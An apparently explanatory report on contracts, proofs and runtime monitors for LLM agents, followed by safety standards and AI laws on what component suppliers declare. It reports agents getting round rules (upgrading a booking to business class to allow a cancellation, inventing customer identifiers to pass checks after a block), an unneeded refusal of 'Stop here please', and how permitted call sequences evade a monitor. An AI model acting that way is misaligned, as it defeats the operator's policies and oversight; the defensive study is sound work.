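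Common procedures, such as a cancellation, have their own plans with preconditions and postconditions. A larger plan relies only on these contracts, much as in Hoare's rule for joining two programs. In a comparison with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the planner could use these smaller plans, but only 38 of 60 passed when it had to write everything itself. This is some of the best direct evidence that contracts between parts make the whole easier to check, although the parts all belong to one plan.

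The proof applies to the plan, but the language model that carries out the plan may not follow it. Soteria therefore also runs a monitor that checks every call against the same rules. If no plan passes in time, the agent works from the best partly verified one, and the monitor has to catch any violations that verification did not rule out.

He and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking a rule, first without any safeguard and then with Soteria.

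| Model | Airline | Retail | Files and documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0, then 60.0 | 20.2, then 35.1 | 2.3, then 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0, then 62.0 | 34.2, then 45.6 | 2.3, then 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0, then 70.0 | 31.6, then 56.1 | 4.7, then 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0, then 88.0 | 46.5, then 90.4 | 11.6, then 18.6 |

No run with Soteria broke a rule, which is unsurprising because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that the monitor enforces. The completion figures are more informative. On retail tasks that required a change to an order, Opus without a safeguard made the expected change only 57% of the time, and it often gathered all the facts and then handed the customer to a human. The plan specified which change to make and when.

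The proof's own contribution is less clear. On the airline tasks, verifying the plan reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 with Gemini. Violations fell to zero only with the monitor added. The researchers didn't test the monitor with an unverified plan, which would have isolated the proof's contribution. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and fewer planning attempts, Soteria completed 50.8% of the airline tasks without a violation and AgentSpec completed 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

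### Proving the monitor

A monitor is software too, so it can have bugs. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) wrote the core of the monitor in *Agenra* in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. Agenra gives an agent limited-use permissions. In the main example, the agent may send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The text must come from the function that removes the private fields, and the address must match the one in a designated directory. The monitor uses up the permission before it sends anything, so a failed attempt also counts.

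The proofs show, among other things, that the agent never uses a permission more often than allowed and that a checked argument has the recorded origin the rule requires. They cover only the core, and much else must be trusted without proof, as with Soteria.

| Trusted without proof | Soteria | Agenra |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The formal rules express the policy | The permissions express the user's task |
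| Tools | Each tool keeps its contract; the monitor stops the run if a result shows otherwise | Tools do only what they declare, and the directory is right |
| Software | The program verifier and the monitor's own code | The Python code around the core, and the Lean compiler |

Agenra's proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, as the shop's repaired payment service has to.

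Agenra is particularly useful for changes to a policy, which can go wrong in a surprising way. Suppose one permission allows an agent to delete file B once, a second allows it to delete file A once, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. The agent can delete A and then B. If the first permission is widened to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can no longer complete the legitimate task of deleting A and then B. It can, however, delete A twice, which the original policy forbade.

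Shivakumar and colleagues built a check for whether a new policy still permits everything the old one did. They tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves, and it approved all 21 that preserved the old permissions and none of the other 30. An approved change can still be unsafe. For example, letting the agent send two reports preserves every old task but also permits a second email to Alice.

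They also had software search all possible runs of the report task up to a fixed length. Searching runs of up to six events took less than a second, but searching runs of up to eight took more than two and a half minutes and 12 million steps. Exhaustive search is therefore realistic only for short tasks.

The trials with real models provide little evidence about the value of the proofs. In one set of adversarial tests, the open model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 runs without a guard and in none with Agenra. A simple handwritten guard did equally well. Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks, with or without a guard. In tests with three configurations of Claude, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so those tests could not show whether Agenra prevents attacks.

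### Measuring how often a layer keeps its contract

Neither proofs nor monitors show how often a planner will propose something bad. A shop needs to know this if it sends every blocked call to staff or can't monitor everything. For such cases, Bhardwaj and colleagues restate a definition from Bhardwaj's earlier work that distinguishes hard rules from soft ones. A single breach of a hard rule breaks the contract, but the agent may breach a soft rule if it recovers soon.

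The definition has three parameters: a probability *p*, a tolerance *δ* and a number of steps *k*. Provided that the preconditions hold at the start, two things must be true:

- with probability at least *p*, the agent breaks no hard rule in the whole session;
- with probability at least *p*, whenever the share of soft rules it satisfies falls below 1 − *δ*, that share returns to at least 1 − *δ* within *k* steps.

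Suppose the shop has one hard rule, the refund limit, and five soft rules about replies, such as being polite and mentioning the order number. It chooses *p* = 0.95, *δ* = 0.2 and *k* = 2, so the agent must satisfy at least four of the five soft rules.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rules satisfied | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The lapse at step 2 is acceptable because the agent satisfies four rules again by step 4. If it had still satisfied only three at step 4, the session would have failed the second condition. A lapse at the last step always fails because the agent has no time left to repair it.

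Because of the tolerance, an agent could leave out the order number in every reply of every session and still satisfy this contract, since following four rules out of five is enough. If the shop cares about a particular rule, it should make that rule hard or set *δ* to 0. The refund limit has to be hard because later replies don't recover the money.

The hard condition is difficult to meet in long sessions. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 1% risk of a breach, only 82% of sessions are free of breaches. To guarantee that 95% are free of breaches, even if the risks are not independent, the shop would need a risk of at most 0.25% per step. The definition also applies *p* to each of the two conditions separately. With *p* = 0.95, each could fail in a different 5% of sessions, so the agent might meet both in only 90%.

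Testing can support such a claim if *p* is modest. Fifty-nine test sessions without a breach are enough to show with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.95. For 0.999, the shop would need about 3,000. Both figures assume that the test sessions are independent and resemble real ones. A team that checks its results every day and stops when they look good will overstate the reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a statistical test that stays valid no matter when the team stops, and its rate of false approvals was at most 4.7%.

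Ordinary software should do the scoring where it can. A second copy of the planner's model would be a poor choice, because two copies often failed on the same tasks in the researchers' main experiment. The software scores each step from the current state and action, so the state has to include the total of earlier refunds. Otherwise the scores would be excellent even if the shop's original problem remained.

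A measurement also goes out of date when the supplier updates the model. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compute a drift score, which by default weights broken rules at 0.6 and the difference between the agent's recent mix of actions and that of a reference session at 0.4. When the shop's planner began to refund single items, its mix of actions would probably have changed. A high score would have given somebody a reason to investigate, though it would not have shown that anything was unsafe.

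### Errors in turning policy into logic

Each of these methods checks rules that somebody has translated from prose, and the translation can be wrong. For example, the guarantee with the 42-dollar limit, read literally, requires an approval in every session, so a session in which a customer only asks about delivery would end in FAIL. Elsewhere Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in a similar rule by adding "or no refund ever happens", a difference that a tired reviewer could easily miss.

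*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were well formed in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best model with special training got the meaning right in 34.2%. The survey gives this evidence its lowest rating because it comes from one benchmark, which covers planning problems rather than company policies. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would surely do better. But automatic checks of a rule's form catch only badly formed rules, so they miss any well-formed rule that has the wrong meaning.

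Missing rules are at least as big a problem as wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for agents that control robots, 96% of the rules' alarms were correct, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. ContrAgent caught about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs. Correcting its most important reading of the traces would have added only 0.3 percentage points, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the missed quarter to rules for which no contract existed. Agenra's first policy for the report task did not specify which function the text had to come from. On replay, the monitor with the proved core let through five calls that the handwritten guard rejected. After the researchers added the rule, the monitor blocked all five.

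Human review helps. He and colleagues spent a few hours on each set of 24 to 41 rules, going through the policies clause by clause, but still found wrongly encoded and missing rules when they later audited their results. ContrAgent translates each formula back into prose for a reviewer and searches for rules that contradict each other. Neither step is likely to reveal a rule that nobody thought of. Replaying old incidents might, and the shop should run the case of the two lamps against any new set of contracts.

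### Permitted calls with the wrong purpose

A monitor reads tool calls, and the same call can serve a good or a bad purpose. In one of Soteria's comparison runs without a safeguard, a booking didn't qualify for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the agent full marks.

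Soteria's monitor would have stopped that run, because the agent had also skipped checking whether any flights had already been taken. But the two formal rules on cancellation don't check when the booking became business class. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again, checked the flights and cancelled would satisfy both. Someone could add a rule against this sequence, but only after anticipating it.

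Attacks can exploit the same weakness. In recorded adversarial tests with 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for instance because the harm was in the agent's written reply. In the rest, every value in the agent's calls was legitimate. Xiao and colleagues accept that harmful text needs a separate check.

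Checking provenance closes part of the gap. Agenra, like Zheng and Yang's CONTINUITY, can reject an allowed value because it came from the wrong source. This would catch a payment to an account number copied from a forged invoice, but not the upgrade to business class, where every value was genuine.

### Required actions that never happen

An agent can also do harm by leaving something out. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* describes a coding agent that added a "remember me" option to a login page. The functional tests passed, but the agent had not made the server reject expired sessions, so an old login stayed valid longer than intended.

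Such omissions were more common than forbidden actions in the study's sample of coding runs. With the model GLM-5.3, 56.9% of runs left a required safety step undone and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. The sample contains only runs that passed the functional tests, and a language model assigned the labels, so the exact figures are uncertain. Refund agents may also differ from coding agents. Still, a guard that blocked every forbidden action would have left many of these runs unsafe.

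Blocking an agent's actions can't make it take one it has omitted. The requirement that a confirmation eventually follows a refund is a liveness property. An unfinished run can't violate it because the confirmation could still come. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of everything still pending and records a failure if the agent does nothing. Soteria verifies in advance that every successful path through the plan contains the follow-up steps, such as reading a file back after writing it. Both methods work only if someone has written the requirement down.

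Guard models could in principle infer unwritten requirements from the task. On 240 runs that human experts had checked, the best of 14 existing models found 49% of the missing steps, and none listed them all correctly in more than 10% of the runs. A guard trained for the purpose found 58%. Its advice raised an agent's rate of secure task completion from 6.5% to 15.1%, but about 85% of tasks were still unfinished or insecure.

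### The cost in completed tasks

Dantas and colleagues report a study in which software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a block, the agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the next check. Critics of strict monitoring can cite this result, but it is weak evidence about current agents because the study used two fairly small open models and nobody has replicated its figures.

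Other results suggest that how much a check reduces task completion depends on how precise the check is and what the agent can do after a block. In the ContrAgent test, the second language model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the formal contracts did, but it let the agent complete only 24% of the permitted tasks, compared with 90% under the contracts. Dantas and colleagues also describe Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden call with a permitted alternative. It raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%.

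Soteria's results on files and documents show the trade-off. Without a safeguard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter to the operator. Many of the violations were failures to read a file before or after writing it, which are often harmless, and an operator who considers them trivial would lose useful work. The shop would probably accept the trade-off for refunds, because a blocked payment goes to a member of staff and the customer can still get the money.

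### How much has been tested together

An operator wants to know how many of its requirements the rules can express, how much delay the checks add, how many tasks the agent completes safely, and whether the results hold for other agents and fields. According to Dantas and colleagues, no existing benchmark covers more than two of these four questions. They compared six enforcement systems and found a delay figure, in milliseconds, for only one. They also found no single approach that gives reliable proofs, catches every violation, works for long tasks, captures what people meant and leaves the agent useful.

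The survey's main search ended in May 2026, before the papers on ContrAgent, Soteria and Agenra appeared. A later search by the same team found ten relevant studies that the first had missed, so the survey's negative findings apply only to a sample of the research. ContrAgent and Soteria do better on some of these points. Both report completed tasks, violations and delay for several fields, and both test more than one model. Their figures still can't be compared directly, because each team chose its own tasks and wrote its own rules.

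All three systems supervise a single agent when it calls its tools. Xiao and colleagues leave the composition of contracts between several agents to future work. None of the three tests covers a pipeline like the shop's, in which the classifier's guarantee has to satisfy an assumption of the planner, and the planner's guarantee has to satisfy an assumption of the payment service. If the classifier labelled a report of an electric shock as a refund request, an agent could carry out a verified refund plan, and the monitor would not flag the error unless it had a rule about safety reports.

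## What must suppliers of components declare under safety standards and AI laws?

Nobody can check whether the classifier's guarantee meets the planner's assumption unless both suppliers have written theirs down. Makers of cars and aircraft have rules about this because they buy many parts from firms that don't know where the parts will be used. The rules divide the work between the supplier of a component and the integrator, the company that assembles components into a product. AI laws add the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished product. A shop that builds its own refund assistant is both integrator and deployer.

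### Car parts without a car

ISO 26262 is the main international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", which is a component built for reuse without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier has to assume the vehicle's hazards and design, and it derives the component's safety requirements from those assumptions. Whoever later puts the component into a vehicle must establish that the assumptions are true of that vehicle.

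According to *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), a guide from the certification company Intertek, the supplier states "assumptions of use", which are conditions it expects the final system to meet, such as time limits or safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier also provides a safety manual that explains how the vehicle's manufacturer must integrate, configure and test the component.

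Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, follow one component into two machines. It is software that moves the arm of a wheel loader, a construction vehicle, to a position the driver has stored. One requirement is that the arm stops within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of that position. The software's own commands are accurate to 0.01 radians. The supplier therefore declares three assumptions: the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm's movement deviates from the command by at most 0.01, and the stored position is exact. In the worst case the errors add up to

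0.01 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.04.

The supplier attaches a failure analysis and test results as evidence, and its part of the work is done.

The first machine is a small loader that often works outside construction sites, where an arm that stops in the wrong place could hurt someone. Its manufacturer fits a better angle sensor and adds a code that detects accidental changes to the stored position. The contracts for these additions guarantee what the supplier's component assumes. The second machine is a giant loader that works only on closed sites and does less precise work. Its arm doesn't meet the assumption about movement, so the supplier's guarantee of accuracy no longer applies. But an inaccurate stop isn't a hazard on that machine, so the manufacturer can still use the component. An integrator can sometimes use a component when one of its assumptions is false, provided they know what depended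 on that assumption.

Other assumptions must hold in every machine. A timer in the software stops the arm if it moves for too long, which may mean a hydraulic fluid leak. The timer must be set to between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's normal lifting time. That is 10 to 12 seconds for the giant loader and about 5 to 6 for the small one, whose arm is twice as fast. An engineer who copied the giant loader's setting to the small one would roughly double the time before the software reacted to a leak.

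Šljivo and colleagues point out that the standard tells integrators to validate assumptions but gives little guidance on how. In their example, people still had to match the supplier's assumed requirements to the real ones. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) had already described difficulties in applying the idea when a carmaker, its parts suppliers and their chip suppliers all have to take part.

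### Reusable software in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) addresses the same problem in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which covers parts such as operating systems and software libraries. Before that, integrators negotiated the reuse of evidence case by case with individual certification offices, according to Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005).

Under the FAA's method, the supplier states how much "credit" it claims for each applicable objective in the aviation software guidelines, meaning how far its evidence satisfies that objective. For each objective, it also states its assumptions and the work it leaves to the integrator. The supplier of the shop's original payment service might have written the following.

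| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Objective | Unapproved refunds on an order total at most 200 euros |
| Credit claimed | Partial |
| Assumption | Each order receives at most one refund call |
| Evidence | Tests in which the service rejected every call above 200 euros |
| Work left to the integrator | Show that nothing in the pipeline sends a second call for the same order |

The last entry is the most useful, because it would have told the shop what to check and that nobody else had checked it.

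The integrator must validate the supplier's assumptions and gets no credit for an objective if the assumptions are false. It must also repeat certain tests on the actual equipment, such as timing and memory tests. The FAA accepts a component for the first time only as part of a real certification project, and it stresses in the acceptance letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other. An unchanged component can then go into another aircraft without a new review of its data, as long as it stays within the stated limits and raises no new concerns.

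The FAA also addresses two reasons why AI suppliers write so little down. A supplier must keep a list of every company that uses its component and set up a process with them for sharing reports of problems in service, so it would have no "undeclared consumers" of the kind Sculley and colleagues found at Google. To protect trade secrets, the supplier can place its source code or design with a third party, where the certification authority can inspect it but the integrator normally can't.

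The method is voluntary, and the FAA still lists it as active after 22 years. Companies have a commercial reason to follow it because it lets them reuse evidence they would otherwise have to produce again.

### Safety cases made of modules

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In a modular safety case, each component has its own argument, and the argument for the whole system relies on the conclusions of the component arguments. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such arguments, has a symbol called an "away goal" for a claim that another module supports.

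The payment service's module could contain the away goal "the planner proposes at most one refund step per order", with the supporting evidence in the planner's module. When the planner's developers added refunds for single items, that evidence would no longer have supported the claim. Anyone who followed the link to the planner's module would have found the payment service's argument incomplete, even though the payment service itself had not changed.

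Copying a module's argument into a new safety case is risky, because a claim that matters in one machine may be irrelevant or false in the next. Šljivo and colleagues use software to generate a new argument for each machine from the contracts that hold for that machine. The argument for the giant loader, for example, leaves out the arm's accuracy. An engineer still has to judge whether the contracts are enough to support each requirement.

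### What carries over to learned components

Carmakers have had separate guidance for AI since December 2024, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends ISO 26262 and a related standard to AI. According to the document, detailed requirements aren't possible because the uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. Developers have to construct a safety argument for each project instead.

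*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that ordinary software used to prepare data for an AI model still falls under ISO 26262, while the model itself comes under the new guidance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) says developers should derive the AI's safety requirements from, among other things, a definition of its "input space", the range of inputs it has to handle. This definition serves the same purpose as an assumption about a sensor's accuracy, but it is much harder to write for street scenes or customer messages.

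According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the new guidance also assumes that somebody has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that this assumption doesn't hold for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and otherwise need a human driver. Before setting those rates, the integrator would have to work out how failure rates combine.

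General-purpose language models fit the scheme least well. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a carmaker could previously require a supplier to document its choices from data collection to testing. The supplier of a language model made those choices with no vehicle in mind, and the carmaker can neither control nor inspect most of them. If the model runs on a remote server, ISO covers how the vehicle interacts with it but not how it is developed.

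Feakins and colleagues, who include an engineer at Jaguar Land Rover, tested an open-source pipeline in which speech software transcribes a driver's words and a language model selects a command for the car. They spoke the same 30 requests to the pipeline with each of four models, on a laptop, without a car. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, one of them said "Slow down and move to the right lane", but the speech software produced an empty transcript and the model selected a change to the left lane. In the run with GPT-5.2, the software turned an English sentence into Welsh, and the model still selected the expected command. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, refused the request "Stop here please".

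The first two cases resulted from an undeclared assumption. The model relied on an accurate transcript, but the speech software didn't guarantee one, and nothing stopped the pipeline when the transcript was empty. A contract requiring the speech software to report a failed transcription would have covered at least the first case.

The models were also too slow for steering. The fastest took 1.8 seconds on average to turn speech into a command, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 50 metres in that time. Gemini 3 Flash's slowest response took 105 seconds. But a two-second delay would hardly matter for choosing a destination.

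Feakins and colleagues stress that their experiment shows such failures can happen, but not how often. The models received different transcripts because the researchers spoke each request live. The models' choices matched a simple keyword rule in 57% to 70% of cases, but those figures mean little because the rule maps "Please speed up" to a lane change. The researchers' attempt to write a safety case for the pipeline is more informative. They had to leave several branches incomplete, including the one that needed a working safety monitor.

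| Practice for conventional parts | With a language model |
|---|---|
| The evidence applies to one exact version | Possible with a frozen model, but not if the supplier changes the model under the same name |
| Software can check the assumption, such as a timer setting | Possible for format and length, rarely for meaning |
| The evidence stays valid while the component is unchanged | The error rate can change with the inputs, even if the model doesn't |
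| The supplier knows who uses the component | Possible for a hosted model, but not for one that anyone can download |
| The supplier states what the integrator still has to test | Carries over fully |

The supplier of a guard could fill in the last row today, without any advance in the science of language models. It could state that it tested the guard only on chat messages and that the integrator has to test it on agent traces.

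### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems on the market apply to "high-risk" ones, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that puts it on the market under its own name, which in a pipeline is usually the integrator.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers instructions for use. They must state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and, where appropriate, specifications for the input data. This comes close to a list of assumptions and guarantees. But the instructions describe the finished system to the organisation that uses it, so they needn't mention what the classifier inside it requires from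 the planner.

Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive to comply with the Act. No other law discussed here comes closer to requiring contracts between components, but Article 25 leaves the content to the two parties. The agreement has to state how many calls a component can handle only if the provider needs this information to comply, and the parties may not realise that the provider needs it. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

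The same article makes it risky to use a component for a new purpose. A company that uses a general text classifier to rank job applicants, for example, becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception gives suppliers a legal reason to write down at least one assumption about how their components will be used.

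None of this is binding yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2025. Article 53 requires a model's supplier to inform anyone who intends to build the model into an AI system, whatever the risk class of that system. The shop could therefore benefit from it. Annex XII of the Act sets out the minimum:

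- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the policy on acceptable use
- how the model can interact with outside software and hardware
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the training data.

Much of this is about how to connect the model, with little about how it will behave once connected. The supplier must also give integrators a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, a requirement that a court or regulator could read broadly. But the list doesn't include error rates, so a supplier could cover every item without saying how often its model refuses a request in words and then makes the tool call anyway. Suppliers of open-weight models are exempt from this duty if they also publish certain information about the model, unless it is one of the most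 capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk".

### State laws in the US

Three states have passed laws on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with similar duties but a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

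The main duties in these laws don't require a developer to make an agreement with the companies that build on its model, or to test how the model behaves behind someone else's classifier. The closest equivalent to a declared assumption is the report that California requires with each new frontier model, which must list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. A developer could include a restriction such as "not for unsupervised payments" in that report, but isn't required to be so specific.

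This is mostly a deliberate choice of target. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. Legislators had weapons and loss of control in mind, while an assistant that pays out 100 euros too much falls under ordinary commercial law.

### Standards for agents

Technical standards could cover the connections between components before laws do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, under which it planned to publish guidance. ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The stated priorities don't include a format for declaring components' assumptions.

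OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has a more concrete project called the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines "hooks", points in an agent's software where an outside program can enforce a safety policy while the agent runs. The same policy should then work with agents from different makers. The security company Zenity developed the standard, and Forkast reports that it moved to OWASP in September 2026. A related OWASP project, the *Agent Observability Standard*, defines an inventory of the tools, models and other components that make up an agent. With such an inventory, the shop would at least know whose assumptions it has to collect.

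Microsoft has published a different proposal with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. According to the specification, developers scatter security rules across prompts, filters and application code, with "no single contract" for how to evaluate and enforce them. It defines eight points at which software can check a policy, including before and after each tool call. At each point, the agent's software provides a snapshot of the current situation, and the policy can allow the action, allow it with a warning, deny it or refer it to someone else. The specification also defines what happens if the check itself breaks down.

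Either system could enforce the shop's spending limit, but neither would show that the limit requires a running total. Microsoft's software treats each check separately, so the snapshot has to include any information about earlier events that the policy requires. If the shop's developers left Monday's refund out of Friday's snapshot, the policy would approve the second 150 euros. Both systems' contracts are between an agent and the program that supervises it, so somebody else still has to write down the assumptions that one component makes about another.

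### Auditing the whole chain

If suppliers don't declare their assumptions, an auditor could look for them. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that current audits leave a gap between the model and the finished application. Model audits test capabilities, or vary one component while holding the rest fixed. Application audits examine the output, but often can't show which interaction caused it.

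They illustrate this with an imagined mental-health chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a passing complaint leads to a formal report. An audit of the language model would find nothing wrong, because the model wrote a suitable reply to a message that another component had classified as a crisis.

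Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow data through the whole chain and record how each component changes it. They acknowledge several obstacles. Each company sees only its own part, and even when a model is fully open, auditors can't learn from it what prompts and filters others have added. Agents may select their tools during a run, so the chain can differ from one request to the next. Publishing the details could also help attackers.

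The most serious obstacle Neumann and Singh describe also affects contracts. They compare many AI supply chains to a blended soup, in which nobody can say which ingredient tastes wrong because the fault may lie in the combination. The comparison fits a model that receives a system prompt, a customer's stored preferences and retrieved documents all at once, but it fits a payment service less well, because that has a clear boundary and few inputs. An auditor could therefore concentrate on the clear boundaries and test the blended parts together. Neumann and Singh propose this kind of audit as a direction for research and haven't carried one out, so its cost is unknown.

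### Evidence that software can combine

Zhao wants to automate part of this work. Developers run many safety tests but record the results in formats that software can't combine, a problem Zhao calls the "assurance gap". Zhao proposes a standard record with six parts: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the context in which the result is valid. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the component, which changes if anyone alters the file, so a result can't be carried over to a new version unnoticed.

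Rules then combine the records. In the one case study, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and somebody adds 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

and attaches the result to the enlarged collection. Later, the rate of factual errors in the chatbot's live answers rises from 2% to 5%. This exceeds a limit in the safety policy, so the software alerts the engineers and restores the previous version.

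The figure of 0.92 is correct for the collection but may mislead the chatbot's users. If half of the customers' questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents behind the answers is 0.875. Another of Zhao's rules is wrong because it can overstate robustness. When two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, the rule gives the vote the lower score, 0.6, which Zhao calls conservative. But the vote is certain to be right only when both models are right, which may happen in as few as 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 40% of cases.

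These errors are easy to correct, and the format is useful without the rules. The context field is a good place to record a component's assumptions. In the case study, though, the software combines values without checking that their contexts are compatible. That check would have exposed the conflict between the shop's planner and its payment service. Zhao also accepts that some judgements are hard to measure, and suggests that a human expert sign a statement for those.

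### Should contracts be mandatory?

The proposals and laws place the burden on different companies.

| Option | Supplier | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Gives the information and help in the written agreement | Answers for the whole system and writes the instructions | Follows the instructions and monitors the system |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documents the model | No duty under these rules | No duty under these rules |
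| State laws in the US | Publishes a framework and reports incidents | No duty unless it is also a large developer | No duty unless it is also a large developer |
| Audits of the whole chain | Gives auditors access | Records how data moves between components | Gives auditors access to records of use |
| Mandatory contracts on the FAA's pattern | Declares assumptions, evidence and remaining work | Confirms the assumptions and tests the whole | Stays within the stated conditions and reports problems |

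Supporters of mandatory contracts can argue that they make responsibility clearer. After the double refund for the two lamps, the suppliers of the payment service and the planner could each say, correctly, that their component had passed its test. A declaration of the FAA's kind makes it clear that the integrator is responsible for preventing a second call.

However, that clarity moves the loss to the shop. A large supplier could protect itself by declaring that it assumes "adequate safeguards" everywhere else, which would leave a small integrator responsible for nearly everything. The FAA limits this by requiring suppliers to justify why their evidence is valid once the assumptions hold. A law would need a similar rule, for example that an assumption counts only if the integrator can check it.

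The other main benefit is that evidence can be reused. The FAA expects the first acceptance of a component to take extra resources and later ones to take fewer. This is plausible for an operating system that stays the same for years, but less certain for a language model that its supplier replaces every few months, since each replacement needs new evidence.

Small suppliers have the most reason to object to the cost. *Components taken out of context*, a trade press article in Electronic Specifier, recalls that makers of car components were puzzled by ISO 26262 at first and often highly critical of it. Most have since adapted, although they still have to produce a lot of documentation. That is mildly encouraging, but it leaves out any firms that gave up the business. Exempting free components, as the EU does, protects volunteers but leaves more work to the integrator. The shop would get no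 declaration from the author of a free guard and would have to do its own testing.

Critics can also argue that a duty to write declarations produces documents without improving safety. Many model cards already contain warnings so general that no use could violate them, and a legal duty could produce thousands more. Even a precise statement has no effect until somebody acts on it. In the Tempe crash, a note that the path predictor needed stable labels would have helped only if an engineer had compared it with the classifier's output. Aviation has an authority that can inspect the evidence and refuse approval, but nobody does this for refund assistants, and the expense would be hard to justify.

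The objection about timing is strong for any law that prescribes a format. ISO considered AI in cars too varied for detailed requirements, and AI in general is more varied still. Microsoft's example file for its specification still has a beta version number, and Forkast notes that OWASP and NIST are not formally coordinating their efforts. A legislator choosing a format in 2026 could easily choose the wrong one. The law could instead prescribe the content and leave the format open, but such a requirement can be vague, as Article 25 is.

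A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only to components that carry out actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, and require the supplier to state the conditions each guarantee depends on. The integrator would have to show how it had confirmed each condition, by a test or a runtime check. For the shop's payment service, the supplier would write one line and the shop would run one test. The suppliers of the classifier and the language model would have no legal duty to declare anything, so the shop would have to test those layers itself or ask for a declaration before buying.
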